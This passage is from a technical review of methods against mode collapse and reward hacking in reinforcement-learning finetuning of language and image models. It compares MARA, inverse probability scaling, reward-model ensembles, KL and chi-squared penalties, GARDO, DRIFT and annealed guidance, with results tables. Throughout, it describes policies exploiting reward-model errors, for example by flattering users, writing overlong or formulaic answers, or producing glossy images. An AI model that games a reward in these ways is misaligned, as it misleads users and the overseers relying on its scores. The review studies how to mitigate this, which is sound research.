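GX-Chen and colleagues simulated training with 100 possible outputs, each with its own score. One correct output was 15 times as likely as another before training, and it was still 15 times as likely afterwards. Training a small model with a KL penalty can therefore come close to the ideal target. The language model's behaviour suggests that the formula leaves something out.

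The case against the objective is much stronger for learned rewards, which seldom give two outputs the same score. With β at 0.001, any optimiser that reaches the optimum will collapse the policy onto the top-scoring output.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the ideal target itself is varied. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, MARA picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good answer y gets

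new reward = r(z) + β ( ln p_ref(z) − ln p_ref(y) )

In the example with A, B and C, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. With β at 0.1, B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln(5/3), or about 1.05. This bonus exactly offsets B's lower starting probability, so the ideal target gives A and B 50% each.

With the KL penalty subtracted, the reward for a good answer y is r(z) + β ln p_ref(z) − β ln p(y). Only the last term differs between good answers, and it is larger for those the policy currently gives less often. MARA therefore works like an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers. This avoids the main weakness of an ordinary entropy bonus, which also rewards variety among wrong answers.

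In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. This shows that MARA counteracts the collapse, but not that the original target caused it. A bonus for whichever number has become rarer would also counteract drift caused by noise or the update rule.

The researchers then finetuned Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. To test each version, they generated ten answers to each of a set of new prompts, scored them with a different reward model, and estimated how many of the ten were distinct. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each sample with the average of the others.

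| Method | Score from the other reward model | Distinct answers in ten | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO and RLOO barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to prevent. The forward-KL version of MARA produced 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. The reverse-KL version also produced more than RLOO, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. Neither version restored the original model's embedding distance.

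They also used MARA to search for drug-like molecules, with a reward that combined predicted binding to a protein with ease of synthesis. At one setting of the weight that balances the reward against the original model, MARA found 4 to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method, with the same 10,000 reward evaluations. At another setting, REINVENT sometimes found more, for example 1,488 molecules to MARA's 1,404. The two methods' molecules were about equally varied in structure.

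MARA has a theoretical risk when the reward is learned. Its target gives equal probability to every answer above the threshold, including any nonsense that the reward model overrates, however unlikely that nonsense was under the reference model. This removes the KL penalty's usual protection against such strings, so MARA relies on training never sampling most of them.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

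Sinha and colleagues propose a different change, inverse probability scaling. It divides each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of giving that answer. Common answers appear more often but earn less each time, and the two effects cancel. Each score then changes at the rate

r(y) − p(y) × R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. In the example R is 2, so A's score stays still, B's rises at 0.4 and C's falls at 0.4. B catches up with A, and the policy ends at 50% each. In general, each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward.

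*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes a sampled version of the natural gradient that also divides the reward by the probability. It adds the result only to the sampled answer's score. Equally good answers then rise equally on average, so their expected log-ratio stays fixed. Inverse probability scaling also lowers scores in proportion to their probabilities, which moves the ratio toward 1. Both rules can produce huge updates, because dividing by a probability of 1 in 1,000 multiplies the reward by 1,000.

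To limit this problem, Sinha and colleagues estimate each answer's probability from how often it appears in the group of samples, and they set a minimum for the estimate. They added the scaling to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions and a checker that can list them all. They trained Gemma 3 4B on each of three tasks with a reward of 1 for any valid solution, then measured the share of all valid solutions that the trained model found. FlowRL is also designed to spread probability over good outcomes.

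| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, and the reward came from a rule-based checker, so a learned reward model can't explain GRPO's lower variety. But the comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed. The result for graphs also depends on the settings. With groups of four samples, the scaled version found only 17.6% of the solutions, barely more than GRPO. The 43.9% comes from the best of the 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability that the researchers tried.

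In one molecule search, the scaled version found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while REINVENT found one. GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT runs had found more than 5,400 on a similar task with a different protein and twice as many evaluations. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the setup.

Inverse scaling suits puzzles better than open-ended writing. If all samples in a group are different, as essays nearly always are, every answer has the same estimated probability. The method then multiplies all the rewards by the same number, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the effect. Someone has to decide which essays count as the same outcome before the method can have any effect. Sinha and colleagues also say the method doesn't directly apply to PPO with a learned critic (a network that predicts the reward).

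Learned rewards raise another difficulty because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, but the final distribution depends on where zero is. Rewards of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 33% and 67%, but adding 10 to both rewards changes the probabilities to 48% and 52%. Many mediocre answers can also together receive far more probability than a good one. If one answer scores 1 and a thousand others score 0.1 each, the best answer gets less than 1% of the probability.

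### Experiments that would separate the causes

A remedy's success is weak evidence about the cause of the collapse, because MARA and inverse scaling both push towards rare answers regardless of why those answers are rare. Tasks where the ideal target is known in advance would provide better evidence.

Rule-based rewards make it possible to separate the effects of the objective from those of the algorithm. A checker that gives 1 to every valid answer doesn't favour flattery, polish or familiar wording, so a loss of variety among valid answers can't come from errors in a learned reward. The ideal distribution of answers is also easy to calculate from the reference model's proportions. Researchers could measure those proportions before training, then train many copies that differ only in their random seed. If the proportions stayed the same, any lack of variety would come from the reference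 model and an objective that preserves its imbalance. If the same answer came to dominate in every run, the update rule or the shared weights would be the likely cause. If different answers dominated in different runs, sampling noise must have played a part.

Changing one element at a time would further narrow down the cause of the collapse. Taking more samples per prompt reduces noise but, for a plain policy gradient, leaves the average update unchanged. Replacing the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient removes the advantage that common answers have, without changing the objective. Giving each answer its own score, as in the small simulations, removes the influence of shared weights.

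Whether an experiment finds collapse also depends on how it measures variety. Huang and colleagues show that a policy's total entropy is roughly the average of the entropy among correct answers and the entropy among wrong ones, weighted by how often it gives each. If correct answers have 2 nats of entropy and wrong ones have 6, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lowers total entropy from 4.7 to 2.7 nats, even if the relative proportions of the correct answers stay the same. A researcher who tracks only total entropy would mistake this improvement for collapse.

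Learned rewards need a different test, because the ideal target may itself have little variety. Researchers could estimate that target by drawing many answers from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β), as long as a few answers don't dominate the weights. If the trained model is much less varied than this estimate, the algorithm has added to the loss of variety. To measure how much the reward's errors contribute, researchers could train a second copy on the gold reward, with the same β and the same spread of scores. The learned reward's errors couldn't explain any loss of variety that also appeared in this copy.

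## What reduces reward hacking and collapse, and at what cost?

No known remedy eliminates both reward hacking and mode collapse. Combining several reward models, or correcting a known bias in one, reduces reward hacking, but the policy can still collapse onto whatever outputs the improved reward scores highest. Rewarding variety preserves more kinds of output, but they can all share the same flaw. A strong KL penalty limits both problems, but also how much the policy learns.

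The three jokes show why reward hacking and mode collapse need separate treatment. Suppose joke C deserves its lead of 0.2. A hundred perfect reward models would all give C that lead, and at β = 0.01 the ideal target would still put almost all its probability on C. Now suppose a reward model overrates flattery. A bonus for variety would then train the policy to flatter in many different ways. A fair test of a remedy therefore needs a measure of variety and a quality score not used in training.

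### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starts tend to give similar scores to ordinary outputs and different scores to strange ones. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore serve as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining five reward models. The policy can maximise their average score, their lowest score, or their average score minus a constant c times the variance. The last two rules are pessimistic because disagreement lowers the combined score.

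An invented example shows the difference, with c at 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Strange | 0.2, 0.1, 5.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The average favours the strange answer because one model's enormous error outweighs the other four scores. Both pessimistic rules reject it.

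Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a copy of Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on either clean labels or labels with 25% errors. With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Quality fell under the plain average when the labels were noisy, but never under the pessimistic rules.

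PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline in quality but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that penalty kept quality well below what the ensembles reached. In practice, an ensemble therefore lets developers loosen the penalty so the policy can learn more.

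This method requires five finetuning runs and five scores for every output, but no extra pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation further by putting three output layers on one shared network. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward stayed higher with this model than with an ordinary one. But the three layers use the same internal features, so they are likely to share many mistakes.

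### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between ensemble members. If five models' errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error by 55%. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the reduction is 23%, and an unlimited number of models would only raise it to 29%. Pessimism doesn't reduce the shared error either, because that error is the same in every model.

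Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much ensemble members have in common. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and finetuned each copy five times. For each task and size, the resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on test comparisons. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more, including about answers that other models scored much lower. Disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of the reward models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

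Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in finetuning, and both worked better than single models. But pretraining five models takes far more compute than finetuning one model five times, and few developers could do it at the size of current models.

Even these ensembles left some reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, while those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. All the members were trained on the same comparisons, so they had learned to reward the same superficial signs of quality.

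This helps explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They took their labels from the gold model that later scored the policies. If that model gives long answers higher scores, a proxy that learns to do the same makes no error by this measure. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for flaws in the outputs. Ensembles work well against random errors and guesses about unfamiliar outputs, but not against a bias in the data.

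Combining scores also requires care because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. One ensemble member may, for example, score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do. The lowest score will then nearly always be that member's, so taking the minimum is almost the same as using that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

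### Correcting a bias in an image reward

When developers know which feature a reward model scores too highly, they can try to remove that bias directly. Chen and colleagues do this for HPS-v2.1, which scores glossy pictures too highly. HPS-v2.1 turns the prompt and the picture into two vectors and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture, so Chen and colleagues looked for a shift of the prompt vector that would have a similar effect with any prompt.

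D²-Align first freezes the generator and trains a single vector b for 3,000 steps. It adds b to the prompt vector to get one version, subtracts b to get another, and then moves from the second version past the first. With the paper's setting, and ignoring some rescaling, the corrected prompt vector is the original plus 2b. D²-Align then freezes b and finetunes the generator on the corrected score.

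D²-Align gave higher scores than the original FLUX generator on three preference models that it hadn't trained on. It trained the generator for only 20 steps, though, while the policy-gradient methods in the same comparison ran for 300. A fairer test puts the correction into DanceGRPO and leaves the rest of that method unchanged:

| Measure | FLUX before finetuning | DanceGRPO | DanceGRPO with correction |
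|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1, uncorrected | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 6.068 | 6.353 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.677 |
| GenEval (objects named in prompt) | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 |
| Variety of style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 |
| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 |

The correction repaired most of the damage to the other scores and raised variety above the original level, but it also removed more than four fifths of the gain in HPS-v2.1. Some of that gain was presumably superficial polish, so losing that part does no harm. However, the aesthetic and GenEval scores ended slightly below FLUX's, and ImageReward was almost unchanged, so the corrected run did not clearly improve the pictures.

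The method chooses the b that gives the highest scores to the original generator's pictures, without human labels to show which scores are inflated. The corrected reward may therefore work partly by favouring pictures like those the generator already produces, much as a KL penalty does.

Twenty evaluators chose the best of five methods' pictures for 100 prompts, and they picked the full method, D²-Align, 48.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In a separate vote on variety, it won 34 to 37% of choices for faces, styles and tones. The correction works only for reward models that compare a prompt vector with a picture vector, and each one needs its own b.

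### Finding the right KL penalty

A KL penalty addresses both reward hacking and collapse, because it discourages the policy from moving towards outputs the reward model overrates and from dropping other outputs. Its main practical problem is that nobody knows the right weight in advance. Jena and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50, and the best weight for one of their two Stable Diffusion generators was 100 times the best weight for the other. Each trial took four hours on eight H100 chips, or 32 GPU hours. Testing all eight weights therefore takes 256 GPU hours for one generator and one reward, and about 1,000 for two generators and two rewards. The right weight also depends on the amount of data, since more comparisons can support a larger KL budget.

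LoRA scaling is an alternative that takes less compute, because the developer finetunes only once. When generating pictures, the developer multiplies the trained LoRA correction by a number between 0 and 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original weights. In Jena and colleagues' tests, this tended to balance reward and variety better than the KL penalty when PickScore was the reward, and worse when HPSv2 was.

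The penalty also slows learning, even when the weight is well chosen. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects, using examples with one to nine, and then tested it on ten. The original generator drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. GRPO raised this to 28% without a penalty, but only to 9% with β at 0.04. A penalty discourages new skills as well as new ways of fooling the reward model, because both make the generator draw things it seldom drew before.

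### A penalty that grows faster for rare outputs

The KL penalty charges only for the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty, which grows in proportion to the ratio itself:

χ² = ½ Σ p_ref(y) ( p(y)/p_ref(y) − 1 )²

Write z for p(y)/p_ref(y). With both penalties at weight β, the optimal policy satisfies

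r(y) = β ( z + ln z ) + constant

With KL alone, the right-hand side has only ln z, so z grows exponentially with the reward. The extra z makes the growth at most linear. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, no output can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was in the reference model, compared with e^(R/β) times with KL alone.

In the example from an earlier section, the reference model gives the gibberish answer D once in a billion times, but D's mistaken score of 1.3 is the highest, ahead of 1.2 for joke C. At β = 0.005, the KL penalty alone produces a target distribution that gives D a probability of 83%. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces that probability to about 1 in 35 million.

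The penalty also limits how wrong the average learned reward can be. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) on the reference model's own answers. For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error ≤ ε √(1 + 2χ²)

If ε is 0.1 and χ² is 12, the reward model overstates the policy's average reward by at most 0.5. KL provides no such limit, which is why it can fail to control the rare, enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. In the earlier example of such errors, one policy has a KL of only 0.15 nats from the reference model but a χ² of about 50,000.

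Huang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a version of DPO that replaces ln z with z + ln z in the loss. With a suitable β and n comparisons of the reference model's answers, the trained policy falls short of any chosen rival policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the average of the rival's own ratio z over its outputs. If the rival always gives an answer that has a reference probability of 1 in 10, C is 10, and the policy can match it with a moderate amount of data. If that probability were 1 in a billion, the same guarantee would require 100 million times as many comparisons. The guarantee holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy, and the constant grows quickly with the range of the rewards.

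The penalty also slows improvement where the reward is right. At β = 0.1, the target produces joke C 20% of the time instead of 45%, whether or not C deserves its score. The penalty doesn't prevent collapse when β is small. At β = 0.01, joke A's probability is about 1 in 3,700, which is far higher than 1 in 81 million but still so low that a user would hardly ever see the joke.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

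GARDO is designed to avoid the drawbacks of penalising every sample by penalising only a few. It gives each picture in a batch a suspicion score, which is the share of the other pictures it outscores on the training reward minus the average share it outscores on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. A picture that outscores 90% of the batch on the training reward but an average of 30% on the other two gets a score of 0.6. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores.

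The method also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after at most 100 steps. To encourage variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image network DINOv3, so a near copy of another picture adds almost nothing to the update. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad picture isn't rewarded for being unusual.

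He and colleagues used GenEval as the training reward in one of their main tests. HPSv3 and PickScore played no part in the training:

| Method | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
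| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as well as unpenalised GRPO and did much less damage. The variety term raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original generator's level. But both held-out scores remained slightly below their starting values, so some reward hacking persisted. Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty improved both of those scores, at the cost of more than 40% of the gain in GenEval. (That run also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a free change that on its own improved the held-out scores a little.)

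The gain in diversity needs a caveat, because training and the test both used DINOv3 to measure diversity. The gain also depends on the task and the algorithm. When the reward was the accuracy of written text in the picture, diversity ended at 21.60, about where it started. When He and colleagues combined GARDO with a different algorithm, DiffusionNFT, diversity fell by a third to 14.57, although HPSv3, a held-out measure of picture quality, rose to 12.17.

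Replacing the reference model also loosens the limit on drift, because each replacement lets the policy move away from the original again. If training reached the ideal target before every replacement, ten replacements at β = 0.04 would lead to the original model's target for β = 0.004. Preventing drift would then depend mostly on the gate and the variety term. He and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its dependence on extra reward models, and they doubt whether it would scale to video. An error that those models share with the training reward would pass through the gate, as it would through an ensemble.

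### Changing what the policy learns from

Liu and colleagues keep the usual objective but change the samples, the prompts and the reward. Their method, DRIFT, has three parts:

- For every prompt it generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together, according to a network that estimates visual similarity. This tends to exclude pictures with extreme rewards.
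- It adds random noise to the prompt's internal representation during training, with more noise in the early denoising steps.
- It adds a bonus for each picture's average distance from the others in its group, with a cap so that bizarre pictures can't earn too much.

DRIFT, MARA and inverse-probability scaling all give rare outputs more reward. DRIFT needs only the distances between images, while the other two need each output's probability or a count of distinct outcomes.

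Liu and colleagues report that DRIFT gives 3.88 to 81.42% more diversity than rival methods at matched reward. The range is wide because it covers 16 comparisons across four measures of diversity, two generators and two reward models. Each figure is an average over five or six rivals. The smallest is for the Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where one rival scored higher than DRIFT. The largest is for recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Recall is the share of the original generator's pictures that lie close to some picture from the finetuned one. Plain GRPO's recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 0.07, so a rise of 0.10 is an improvement of about 150%.

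The table shows the results behind that largest figure, with PickScore as the training reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | PickScore | Visual distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.17 | 0.647 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 0.14 | 43.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 0.17 | 44.0 |

The rewards aren't closely matched. DRIFT's is the highest, which makes its lead in variety more impressive, because a higher reward usually comes with less variety. Still, DRIFT restored only about a third of the visual distance that GRPO lost. GARDO lost almost a third of the original distance here, so its GenEval result doesn't carry over to this learned reward, at least as Liu and colleagues ran it.

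The DRIFT paper doesn't report a preference score that wasn't used in training, so a reader can't tell how much of the higher PickScore reflects better pictures. DRIFT also takes longer to train, because generating the extra pictures and choosing among them raised the time per round by 28%, from 401 to 513 seconds. Choosing among the pictures seems worthwhile, because training on 8 selected from 16 gave a higher reward and more variety than training on all 16.

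The variety bonus in DRIFT changes which pictures earn the most, although Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They build on a classic theorem about bonuses that equal the change in some quantity from one step to the next. The theorem requires that quantity to be zero at the end of the process, so that the bonuses cancel. In DRIFT, it is zero at the start and equals the finished picture's distance from the others at the end. A bonus that left the optimal policy unchanged could not make a collapsed optimum more varied.

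### Using the original model for the early steps

Some remedies leave the finetuned weights alone and change how people use them. Jena and colleagues' annealed guidance runs the original and the finetuned image generator together and mixes their predictions at each denoising step:

prediction = γ × original + (1 − γ) × finetuned

The weight γ on the original generator starts at 1, when the picture is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the last step. The original generator therefore supplies the variety in pose and composition, and the finetuned one supplies the style that people preferred. A KL penalty during training restrains every step equally, including the late steps, where finetuning is meant to change the style.

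In tests on two generators and two reward models, annealed guidance gave a better balance of reward and variety than a KL penalty or LoRA scaling, by a clear margin with PickScore and a smaller one with HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people judged its pictures both more varied and better than those of the finetuned generator alone. A user can also adjust γ without retraining. Annealed guidance needs extra computation for every picture, because steps that mix the two predictions run both networks, but it still needs much less than optimising the starting noise of each picture separately. Jena and colleagues estimate that one such method would need 775 GPU hours for a standard set of about 1,600 prompts, compared with less than half an hour for annealed guidance.

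Annealed guidance is much better at restoring lost variety than at correcting errors of content. It relies on each kind of picture the original generator produces having a high-reward version nearby. This is usually true of style, but if the prompt asks for four wolves and the early steps have laid out three, the late steps can't easily add another. Jena and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well pictures matched their prompts. Reward damping instead corrects an error in steering, by weakening the reward's influence in the early steps.

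### Asking for several answers at once

With a language model, a user can recover some variety by changing the request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for typical text, propose verbalised sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

They argue that collapse pushes a model towards the most typical reply, which depends on the kind of request. If the request is for one joke, that reply is the most typical joke, but if it is for a distribution of jokes, the reply is a list that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining data. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests, with larger gains for more capable models, and they found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

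Asking for five answers, each with a probability, works on any chat model, even one whose weights are secret, and needs no training. The user pays for five answers to get one. The stated probabilities are generated text, so they may not match how often the model would give each answer. The method also can't recover a joke that the model can no longer write, or correct for a reward that taught the model the wrong thing. For example, a model that learned to flatter its users can list five different compliments with plausible probabilities when the honest answer is a criticism.
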